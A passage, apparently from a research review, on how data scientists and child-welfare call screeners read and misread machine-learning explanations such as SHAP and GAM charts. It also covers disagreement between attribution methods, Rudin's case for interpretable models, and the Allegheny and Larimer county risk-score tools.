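| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the bottom row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers in the data. The scores are in log odds, so the same increase in score changes a probability by different amounts depending on where it starts. A score of +1 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises 90 per cent only to 96 per cent. The tutorial covered the scores, but few participants seem to have absorbed it. Accuracy on the factual questions overstates how well people understood the charts, because someone can correctly identify the third-longest bar without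 knowing the unit.

The axes also covered different ranges in different charts, so bars of the same length could represent very different contributions. One participant called this a "cardinal sin of visualization" and complained that the charts encouraged fast thinking when every detail in them required slow thinking. Many others did not notice the different ranges and misjudged how much each input had contributed. Kaur and colleagues recommend designing tools that make people deliberate, for example by letting them ask follow-up questions.

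### Rudin's case for readable models

When people struggle to read SHAP charts, one response is to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for this. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a judge or doctor cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10 per cent.

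An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

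These objections apply less directly to SHAP, whose exact values always add up to the model's output. Rudin's complaint that explanations leave out too much applies more to SHAP. She points out that a saliency map may highlight nearly the same pixels as evidence that a picture shows a husky and as evidence that it shows a flute. The map shows the user which pixels mattered but not how the model used them. SHAP values similarly leave out how the inputs combine.

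Rudin argues that opaque models are usually no more accurate than readable ones on tables of meaningful inputs, such as medical or criminal records, although developers often defend them as more accurate. Three short rules based on age and number of past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. With that many items, if staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A readable model also lets a judge see what it leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

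The closest parallel to the exercise with the census data is a project Rudin worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from reading the models to find problems in the data, then correcting them. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task may need an opaque model, but says she has not come across one. She also says that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can apply.

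Kaur and colleagues' results support part of this argument. GAM users read their charts better than SHAP users did and were more suspicious of a model whose explanations made no sense. However, the two packages draw their charts differently, so some of the GAM users' advantage may have come from better design. The researchers wanted to use SHAP on the same GAM, but this took too much computing power.

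Faithfulness did not protect GAM users from the planted faults. The age curve showed exactly what the model computed, including the spike at 38, and the participant who said that it "makes sense" was using a GAM. Rudin's argument establishes that a readable model gives its user a true account, but not that the user will question it. People on the New York project spent a long time questioning theirs.

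Clarity may make overconfidence worse. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an experiment on whether people can read an explanation correctly and recognise its limits. Participants understood what the explanations stated equally well for two models, but they were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions about the model that seemed easier to understand, even though the explanations were true.

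### Working with and without the tools

Neither the observation study nor the survey included people working without an explainability tool, so neither could show whether the tools helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They recruited 119 people who worked with machine learning and gave them the census data, again with the false ages of 38. One group had an ordinary programming notebook with no ready-made explanations. Two had fixed charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools with many more features, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

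| Group | People | Correct answers | Minutes spent | Mental effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explainability tool | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (GAM) | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (SHAP) | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

People without a tool did best, and accuracy did not differ significantly between GAM and SHAP users. This weakens the hope that a readable model would solve the problem by itself. Kaur and colleagues explain the result by satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. The fixed charts gave people a plausible answer at once, so they stopped looking. The interactive tools were meant to make people think harder, but users found them burdensome and resorted to guessing. Those without a tool more often wrote their own code and read the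 documentation, and so learned more about the model.

The gap of about 17 percentage points is less than one question out of five. It may also partly reflect how the researchers wrote the questions. They deliberately included wrong answers that looked right to somebody glancing at a chart, such as one that cited the large negative bar for the intercept, the constant the model adds for everyone. People without charts on screen had less reason to choose these answers. They also had hints, some working code and a link to software that could produce explanations. The experiment therefore compares receiving finished charts with having to work out an analysis, and does not show that people do better with no explanation at all.

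In the 2020 survey, people who read the charts accurately were more confident that they understood them, but in the later experiment, people who gave more correct answers were less confident in those answers and more likely to think the data contained errors. The two results are compatible because the survey tested whether people could read values off a chart, while the experiment tested whether they could reason about the model. Experience with machine learning did little to prevent satisficing, although people who had spent more time with explainability tools were slightly less likely to choose answers that merely looked right.

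### Different data, different users

The 2020 findings come from a narrow setting. All eleven people in the observation study worked for one company, and the survey recruited through mailing lists at a large technology company and through social media. Most of the eleven barely knew the census data and had one session with it, whereas people who work with a dataset for months may recognise a suspicious value immediately. Nobody's job or customers depended on the answer. The findings also cover only tabular data and the charts that the two packages produced in 2020.

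Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the observation study with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. He used records of applicants for home-equity credit and planted a similar fault, setting the average age of an applicant's accounts to 78 months for 10 per cent of good borrowers. This time nine of the ten noticed the spike. They did no better with the subtler faults. Only one noticed the duplicate categories, and two noticed that an input appeared twice. They were much less willing to deploy the model, rating its readiness at 2.85 out of 7. None of them trusted a tool because it was popular.

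Participants who noticed the spike did not always act on it. One GAM user asked, "Why does that jump happen at that peak?" and then gave the explanation the top rating for both how well they understood it and how reasonable they found it. Another proposed removing the suspicious records and refitting the model, which would have been a sensible next step. Baghele found more disuse than misuse, but his count of disuse included people who saw something odd and did not pursue it.

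The bankers may have been more cautious because they worked in a regulated business, and several wanted to check the explanations with colleagues who knew the business. The data may also have mattered, since it is easier to invent a reason why people of 38 earn well than to invent one for accounts that are 78 months old. Baghele suspected that more familiar inputs would have led to more misuse. The study had ten participants and one person interpreting the interviews, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

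Experienced users can distrust an explainability tool for the wrong reasons. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Novices built their whole understanding around SHAP and tended to accept its charts as the truth. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often wrote their own code. Several experts saw evidence of faults in the data or the model but blamed SHAP and trusted it less. Only two correctly distinguished those faults from problems with SHAP itself.

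The novices scored 80.9 per cent on questions about the model and the experts 74.2 per cent, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the study was between 21 and 30, so even the "experts" were young. The old confusion about units persisted. One expert, trying to interpret a SHAP value, was "not sure if minus 0.86 is actually a slope". It is not, and reading it as one is one of the common mistakes Sarpong and Commey found in published papers.

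Software companies also offer these charts to people who cannot program. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues added three kinds of explanation, including a version of SHAP, to DashAI, a free tool for building models through menus. They asked ten novices and ten machine-learning experts to produce and interpret explanations of a model that predicted which customers would leave a company. The success rate was at least 80 per cent on each task, and was lowest for SHAP.

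Participants succeeded if they displayed the explanation and interpreted it aloud. The published criteria did not require the interpretation to be correct, so the GAM user who thought the spike at 38 made sense would have passed. The high success rates show that a menu can remove the need to write code, which is an obstacle for many people. They don't show whether novices can tell a sound model from a faulty one.

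Participants liked the explanations, and novices tended to rate them more highly than experts did, though this difference could have been due to chance. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased users' confidence, but the study had no comparison group without explanations. Worryingly, the median participant strongly agreed that the explanations showed how accurate the model was. Two of the three displays show only how inputs affect the model's output, not whether that output is right. The third ranks inputs by how much the model's performance falls when their values are shuffled, but a high rank doesn't mean the model performs well.

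## Data scientists facing explanations that disagree

A data scientist who doubts one explanation can run another method on the same prediction, but the two explanations often conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024, first circulated in 2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two nearly always used several methods, and 21 had often found conflicts between the explanations.

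### What counts as a disagreement

The interviewed data scientists checked whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They also compared the relative order of inputs they cared about, such as salary and credit score. They did not compare the raw numbers, which would differ even if the methods agreed, because different methods use different units. A gradient is a slope, while a SHAP value is a share of the gap between the output and an average.

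Krishna and colleagues turned these checks into measures. Each one takes the k inputs with the largest attributions from each explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs, and compares the two lists:

- Feature agreement = inputs on both lists ÷ k
- Rank agreement = inputs on both lists in the same position ÷ k
- Sign agreement = inputs on both lists with the same sign ÷ k

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, and k is 4.

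| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Debt (−) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Tenure (−) |
| 4 | Tenure (+) | Postcode (+) |

Income, debt and tenure appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 3/4. None has the same position on both, so rank agreement is 0. Income and debt have the same sign on both lists but tenure does not, so sign agreement is 2/4. The conflict over tenure is probably the most serious for a loan officer, since the two methods disagree on whether the applicant's years in her job help or hurt her application.

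A rank agreement of 0 overstates the difference between the lists, because each shared input's rank differs by only one place. The researchers also tried a version that gives partial credit for near misses, on which this example would score 0.56. They also measured the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, using inputs the user picks in advance. For income, debt and tenure that share is 2/3, since the methods differ only in whether income or debt comes first.

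### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any model, alter the inputs and observe how the output changes. The other four use gradients. One reports the gradient itself, SmoothGrad averages it over many slightly altered copies of the case, and Gradient × Input multiplies it by the input's value. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the case.

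| Data | What the model predicts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 inputs | A defendant's risk score, high or low | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants |
| German Credit, 20 inputs | An applicant's credit risk | Disagreement generally stronger than on COMPAS |
| News sentences | The topic of the article | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
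| Photographs | The object shown | LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on large patches, but gradient methods hardly agreed on single pixels |

Random variation is unlikely to have caused the disagreement, because the researchers used enough samples for each explanation to stabilize. Some pairs of methods also agreed reliably, the plain gradient with SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. On the photographs, the rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

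Some of the measures can make the methods seem to agree more than they do. On COMPAS, the researchers compared the top five of only seven inputs. Two lists drawn at random would share 71 per cent of their entries on average, so high feature agreement there is weak evidence that the methods agree. Disagreement was similar or stronger for neural networks compared with simple logistic regression. The researchers suspected that more inputs also increased disagreement, but they saw no drastic change when they later compared datasets with between 7 and 128 inputs.

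### How data scientists chose between them

To find out what people do when explanations conflict, Krishna and colleagues showed five pairs of bar charts to each of 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from three companies. The two charts in a pair came from different methods and explained why a neural network had rated a COMPAS defendant as high risk. According to the study's appendix, the researchers chose the defendant on whom each pair of methods agreed most closely in rank. Even so, 68 per cent of responses said that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed.

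Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7 per cent. In 38 per cent of cases they answered that it depended.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently its paper was published. Almost as many answers were based on intuition, and 23 per cent of participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. One wrote, "I use LIME for structured data."

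None of these rules shows whether the chosen explanation is right about the model. A newer paper may describe a better method, or one designed for a different question. Choosing by intuition has the same weakness as checking an explanation against expert judgement. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might reveal bias in the data. Someone who chose the more sensible-looking chart would have missed this possible sign of bias.

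Of the 19 participants who had used explanation methods and answered the question, 14 had come across explanations that disagreed in their own work. Seven relied on a personal rule, such as a favourite algorithm or the package with the best documentation. Five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The study's best-known finding, that 86 per cent of responses showed an arbitrary rule or no way to decide, therefore comes from 12 of 14 people. This is good evidence that the problem exists, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of how common it is.

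### Different methods answer different questions

A few participants doubted that they had to choose between conflicting explanations. One said the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with some baseline or the model's "immediate local behavior". Several researchers have since developed this point in reply to Krishna and colleagues, arguing that two methods can disagree and both be correct because they measure different things.

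A simple model shows how. Suppose a lender computes a score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns £25,000 and owes £10,000. The average applicant earns £28,000 and owes £4,000.

| Method | Question it answers | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much would the score change for each extra £1,000? | +2 | −3 |
| Gradient × Input | How much does this amount add, compared with zero? | +50 | −30 |
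| SHAP | How much does this amount add, compared with the average applicant? | −6 | −18 |

Every figure is correct, but Gradient × Input ranks income first and the other two methods rank debt first. SHAP gives income a negative value because the applicant earns less than average, even though earning more would raise her score.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. They reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS, then sorted the methods for neural networks into four groups: plain gradients, methods with a built-in baseline, methods with a user-chosen baseline, and methods based on Shapley values, which average over many baselines. To test which methods recover an input's real contribution, they generated data from known formulas, trained networks on it, and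 measured how strongly each method's attributions correlated with the true effects across 1,000 test cases.

Most methods outside the gradient group agreed with one another once the inputs were rescaled to average zero. The Shapley-based methods tracked the true contributions best overall. Plain gradients tracked them badly but were very good at distinguishing inputs that mattered from inputs that did not. The data contained no correlated inputs and no interactions, where one input's effect depends on another. Real lending data usually has both, so the agreement may be weaker in practice.

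Koenen and Wright's measure of agreement can also hide disagreement about a single case. In the lending example, the Gradient × Input figure for income is exactly 56 higher than the SHAP figure for every applicant, so the two would correlate perfectly across a thousand applicants. But a loan officer looks at one applicant at a time, and for this one she sees +50 on one chart and −6 on the other. Koenen and Wright warn that ranking inputs by size within a single case is a poor way to decide which is more important. Yet the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed judged explanations partly by their top features and how these were ordered.

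In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight popular methods all fit a simple linear model to the complex one near a given case. The eight include all six from the disagreement study, which two of the three researchers had also worked on. The paper traces the conflict to how each method chooses the nearby cases. SmoothGrad nudges each input slightly, for instance, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP switch inputs on and off. The methods also differ in how they measure the error of the fit.

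No method can therefore be best everywhere. Han and colleagues proved that however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear approximation to the model over all possible inputs. If the model is itself linear, that minimum is zero and the result is trivial. Even then, the methods can report different quantities, as the lending example shows.

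This also undermines settling a dispute by testing the explanations and keeping the one that does best. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each method had ranked as unimportant, which should barely change the output if the ranking is right. LIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods did best when they set those inputs to zero, but SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added small random amounts instead. The two data scientists who proposed measuring faithfulness would still have had to choose a measure, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many that users are left unsure how to proceed.

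### Can users act on this?

The reply explains the disagreement well, but it helps only users who know which question they are asking and which method answers it. Published advice on choosing a method can also conflict. For continuous data such as incomes, Han and colleagues recommend plain gradients, SmoothGrad or a variant of LIME, because these recover the weights of a linear model (2 and −3 in the lending example). Koenen and Wright found plain gradients and SmoothGrad unsuitable for explaining a prediction and got their best results from Shapley-based methods. Both guides are right for their different targets, but the popular rule that SHAP suits tabular data matches only Koenen and Wright's.

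Advice by data type is also hard to apply when a dataset mixes types. Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and similar methods for yes-or-no inputs, but consider none of the eight methods suitable for discrete inputs such as counts. A loan application typically contains continuous, yes-or-no and discrete inputs, such as the applicant's income, whether she owns a home, and how many credit cards she holds.

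Most users start with a vaguer question about which inputs were important. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that attribution methods are all presented as answering it, but that their results differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean and the median, which nobody ranks against each other because people know what each one describes. With attributions, it is often unclear how the number relates to any question a person would ask.

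Bordt and colleagues conclude that SHAP and gradient methods will mainly help people with training in data science, but even that may be optimistic. Few of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' survey could say what the axis of a SHAP chart measured, and scientists regularly misread p-values, which are simpler and have an agreed meaning. Han and colleagues, Koenen and Wright, and Bordt and colleagues offer proofs, simulations and arguments, but none of them tested whether people choose better after learning which question each method answers.

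Having several defensible explanations also makes abuse possible. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives an example from Australian credit data in which every feature can appear in the explanation of a single loan decision if the lender switches between counterfactual algorithms. A lender that did not want to mention a particular input could pick an algorithm that leaves it out. It could then defend the choice by saying that the methods answer different questions, but that defense is credible only if the lender fixed the question before seeing the answers.

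### Attempts to resolve the disagreement

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), one early proposal, trains the model so that explanation methods agree, and lets the developer control how much they disagree. This spares users from seeing two conflicting charts. But agreement between two methods doesn't show that either answers the user's question, and if both attribute a prediction to the wrong thing, their agreement could make the mistake more persuasive.

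More recent work tends to treat disagreement as information. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how methods fill in absent inputs and how they handle interactions, and searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. Suppose debt affects a lending model's score only for applicants below a certain income. Methods may conflict when they average over all applicants, but should conflict less within each income group. Users who know a case falls in a region of agreement could worry less about which method to use. Splitting the data doesn't remove every conflict, because when inputs are correlated, methods can disagree even about an input that enters the model as a simple added term.

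Two data scientists can both report "SHAP values" for the same prediction and still disagree, because SHAP can fill in a missing input in different ways. Sarpong and Commey describe two common ones, which are to draw the value from the data regardless of the other inputs, or to draw only values that fit them. These give the same Shapley values only if the inputs are independent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices, including what the method compared the case with and what it counted as nearby. The checklist would let a data scientist find out why her chart differs from a colleague's, but she would still have to decide which comparison matters for her work.

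*XALIGN* (2026) shows attributions and if-then rules for the same model side by side, so that users can investigate why they differ. Combining explanations has some support. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a survey of the ways explanations go wrong, cites an experiment in which people understood a model better when they saw counterfactuals together with global attributions. But those two formats clearly answer different questions. Two bar charts that are both meant to show importance may be harder to reconcile.

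Even with a single explanation method, data scientists can get conflicting explanations from equally accurate models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP attributions across models in cases where the models make the same predictions. The attributions still differ depending on the type of model. A bank that replaced one type of model with another could therefore make the same decisions as before but give different reasons for them.

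Users can sometimes avoid choosing between attribution methods. Bordt and colleagues advise anyone interested in a specific property of a model to measure it directly where a measure exists. A data scientist who suspects that a lending model treats two groups differently can compare the groups' approval and error rates. She will learn more from that comparison than from two conflicting charts of how much weight the model gave to postcode.

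## Child welfare call screeners

The social workers who handle reports to child-protection hotlines in the United States cannot test a model when they doubt its explanation, as a data scientist can, and some of them get no explanation at all. Two groups of researchers have studied these workers closely. One studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who saw only a risk score, and the other designed explanations to accompany a similar score in Larimer County, Colorado. Such research had been rare, and *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one earlier study that had asked child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

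When someone such as a teacher or relative reports a worry about a child, call screeners read or hear the allegation and look at the family's records. They then decide whether to "screen in" the report, so that the agency investigates it, or screen it out, so that the agency only records it. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that US agencies received 4.3 million reports in 2018, investigated 56 per cent of them, and found abuse or neglect in about one in six of those investigated. Screening out a real case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation can cause a family lasting distress.

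The models in both counties use hundreds of facts from public records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. They convert the estimate into a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led work on both models and co-authored *Sibyl*.

Allegheny County introduced its model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in 2016 and was still using it when the studies of its workers came out in 2022. *AI Mismatches* (2025) cites a 2023 Associated Press report that the tool faced scrutiny from the US Justice Department. Larimer County was still introducing its model in 2021. Either county may have changed or dropped its tool since then, so the findings below apply to the tools as they were at the time of the studies.

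### Allegheny County: a score without reasons

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. In Allegheny, the screener talks to the caller, gathers the records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides whether to screen out the report. If the tool's score is 18 or higher, the supervisor can screen it out only through an override process, which includes writing down the reasons.

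The tool displayed a number or a message that the case required screening in or out, without explaining what had produced it. The county had published documentation about the model online, but it told its staff very little because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Workers remembered learning how to run the tool, but few remembered anyone telling them which facts it used, and one compared relying on it to "religious faith".

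The screeners therefore tried to work out the reasons on their own. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, discussed surprising scores with colleagues, and sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see what changed. Many of their guesses were roughly right.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports raise the score | Past reports did raise it |
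| More contact with public services raises the score | Records of substance abuse raised it slightly, but records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| More people on the report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger victims get higher scores | Mostly true |
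| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

Workers used these mistaken beliefs to decide whether a score was too high or too low. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added two to a case and saw the score rise. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. After experiences like these, some workers thought the tool was unreliable.

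The county had withheld the explanation to keep workers from trying to influence the score, but they tried anyway. One worker, who believed that allegations affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if they seemed likely to raise it unfairly.

### What the score left out

Workers often knew things about a family that the model did not account for. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score even if the child is in no more danger. In one case the score seemed high because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the workers overrode it. In another the score was low, but the workers screened the report in because of a visiting relative who was not in the model's data.

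Kawakami and colleagues cite a statistical analysis by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that Allegheny workers reliably detected and overrode erroneous scores. They did this by comparing the score with what they knew about the case, without an explanation from the tool. An explanation could make this easier. For example, a screener who saw that the father's record accounted for most of a high score would know at once that she could discount the score.

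A more basic difficulty was that screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model estimated the chance of removal from home over two years. A 15-year-old who skips school may get a high score because of the family's long history with public agencies, but a supervisor pointed out that truancy does not put a child of that age at high risk. One screener also noted that only the agency can remove a child, so its own involvement makes removal more likely.

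The designers chose the two-year target so that workers would consider long-term risk as well as the immediate allegation. Some workers rejected long-term risk as a basis for screening. Others were willing to consider it, but nobody had shown them how to weigh it against immediate risk.

### Pressure to follow the score

Workers sometimes followed scores they disagreed with. An internal team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory scores, and several workers felt they must not override them too often. One supervisor said, "Someone's watching." The override form was also extra work, and workers who used it to report apparent errors often got either no reply or an explanation of why the score was right.

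Screeners also felt pressure to limit investigations. One estimated that if they always followed the tool, the county would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers. Caseworkers complained about needless investigations, but they did not see the tool's score, so a supervisor could not easily explain why she had sent them to investigate a case.

Most workers said that the tool played only a minor part in their decisions, and some said that it never changed them. But one of them changed a recommendation from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, although the score was below the mandatory level. Anyone who counted how often decisions matched scores would conclude from cases like this that workers trusted the tool, when they may have been complying with what they thought managers wanted.

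All four supervisors and some screeners consulted the score when they were unsure. One screener found it helpful in cases such as a dirty house, where she worried that her own values might be affecting her judgement. Scores between about 10 and 14 were the least useful, and workers generally ignored them.

More recent evidence fits this account. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. They showed no sign of opposing algorithms on principle, which suggests that they might have given fair consideration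 to a more useful score.

### Testing new designs with the Allegheny workers

In a follow-up, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten ideas for improving the tool with 12 of the same 13 workers, though not everyone saw every idea. The table shows the responses to six of the ideas.

| Idea | Response |
|---|---|
| Let workers add or remove people and facts, then recalculate the score | 8 of 8 expected it to help |
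| Point out facts the worker may have missed when she disagrees with the score | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| List what the tool did and did not take into account | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Show workers how their own past cases turned out | 4 of 6 expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
| Show the outcomes of similar past cases | 6 of 9 expected it to be at least somewhat useful |
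| Show a range of uncertainty around the score | Most found the sketch unhelpful |

Workers wanted more detail than a standard list of factors provides. A display might show that this was the mother's fourth referral, but one screener wanted to know what the reports contained, because all four could concern the same incident. In that case, the count would be weak evidence of risk, even if the tool accurately reported its effect on the score.

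The most popular idea was to give workers some control over the score as well as show them how it was calculated. They wanted to be able to leave out dead relatives, or a father's ten-year-old conviction if he had since turned his life around. To discourage abuse, they suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with written reasons for the change. This would have addressed the county's worry about manipulation more openly than keeping the model secret did.

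The question in the study's title came from a supervisor who objected to seeing similar cases: "I don't care if your neighbor's case is kind of like yours." Others worried that showing past cases would entrench old biases. These objections also apply to the model itself, which predicts what will happen to a family from what happened to families with similar records.

Five workers also discussed the tool's definition of risk, and all five thought it differed from theirs. Kawakami and colleagues conclude that better interfaces may achieve little until someone resolves this difference. Their evidence on the interfaces is limited because workers responded to sketches and descriptions, and people often use a finished tool differently than they expect.

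### Larimer County: Sibyl

Zytek and colleagues built a working tool, Sibyl, over a year of collaboration with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County. A team of screeners there reviews most reports together, usually the day after they arrive. The team spends five to ten minutes on each case, mostly listing and weighing the factors that make abuse more or less likely.

The researchers first watched three teams use the bare score on real reports from the past. They identified four usability problems:

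- Screeners did not trust the score, and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition.
- They had no good way to resolve a disagreement with it.
- They were unsure what it meant and how to use it.
- They worried about the ethics of using it, including the danger that people would look at the number and stop thinking.

Zytek and colleagues then designed five kinds of explanation. Thirteen screeners tried four of them on up to seven cases each, and after each case they said which explanations had helped.

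| Explanation | What it showed | Share of 73 case reviews in which screeners found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific details | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score, calculated with SHAP | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | What past cases with a given score had in common, and how many of those children were removed | 20.5% |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some factors were different | 16.4% |
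| Global factor importance | Which factors mattered most to the model overall | 0% |
| Similar cases | The histories of past cases with similar factors | Not tested, because screeners feared it would bias decisions |

The case-specific list suited the way screeners already worked. They normally set out "risk factors" and "protective factors" side by side, and Sibyl could do the same. The other displays took more time than screeners had, or described the model in general when screeners had a particular child to consider. Part of the preference may be due to the layout, since the case-specific list opened first.

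Larimer screeners found little use for the sandbox, although all eight Allegheny workers who saw a similar idea liked it. The sandbox showed what the score would be if the facts were different, whereas the Allegheny workers wanted to use their version to correct the score for facts they knew and pass on the result. They were also responding to a sketch, without a real case to finish in ten minutes.

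The study did not measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. The case descriptions were real, but the researchers generated the accompanying records artificially to protect privacy, so there were no real outcomes to compare the decisions with. Every screener also had the explanations, so there was no comparison group like those in the experiments with fraud analysts. The 91.8 per cent figure therefore shows which display screeners preferred, not whether they read it correctly or protected more children.

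Screeners most often said they trusted a score because it agreed with their intuition, so the explanations may have done little to change their minds. Some had also hoped the tool would show them what to change in a child's life to reduce the risk. The model could not do that because it had learned correlations, not causes.

### When the inputs are unreadable

The Larimer model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of inputs that is usually considered one of the easiest kinds of model to understand. Screeners still found its explanations confusing. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of the confusion and distrust to the inputs rather than to the model or the type of explanation.

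Developers usually convert inputs into a form the model can calculate with. A regression cannot multiply the word "sibling" by a weight, so developers turn a multiple-choice question into a set of true-or-false inputs. The screener then has to interpret a line such as "role of child is sibling: FALSE".

This preparation can also split one fact into several. The Larimer model had one input for the child's age in years and others for age bands, such as under 1 and between 1 and 3. Suppose a baby's age in years lowers the score by 0.10, being under 1 raises it by 0.60, and not being between 1 and 3 lowers it by 0.05. A complete list would show the baby's age as both a risk factor and a protective factor. Because SHAP contributions add up, the tool can combine the three lines into "Age: under 1, +0.45" without changing the total.

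Zytek and colleagues made this kind of repair in Sibyl by merging related inputs, rewording "child has siblings: FALSE" as "child does not have siblings", and showing ten factors by default instead of more than 400. These changes made the explanation less like the model's calculation but easier for screeners to use.

Some inputs remain confusing however they are worded. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a score, and commented, "I can't imagine is protective." The line was readable, but she could see no reason why a gap in the records would make a child safer. There may have been a statistical reason, for example if the county tended to have incomplete records for families it had seldom dealt with, but the display could not show it. Zytek and colleagues point out that developers can avoid this only by choosing inputs carefully when they build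 the model.

### Can better explanations close the gap?

There is a strong but limited case for better explanations. Workers in both counties asked for reasons for the model's scores. Allegheny staff had formed false beliefs about the model that a simple list could have corrected, and many complaints in Larimer were about wording that the researchers could fix. Explanations could also help workers justify their decisions to one another, which several in Allegheny wanted.

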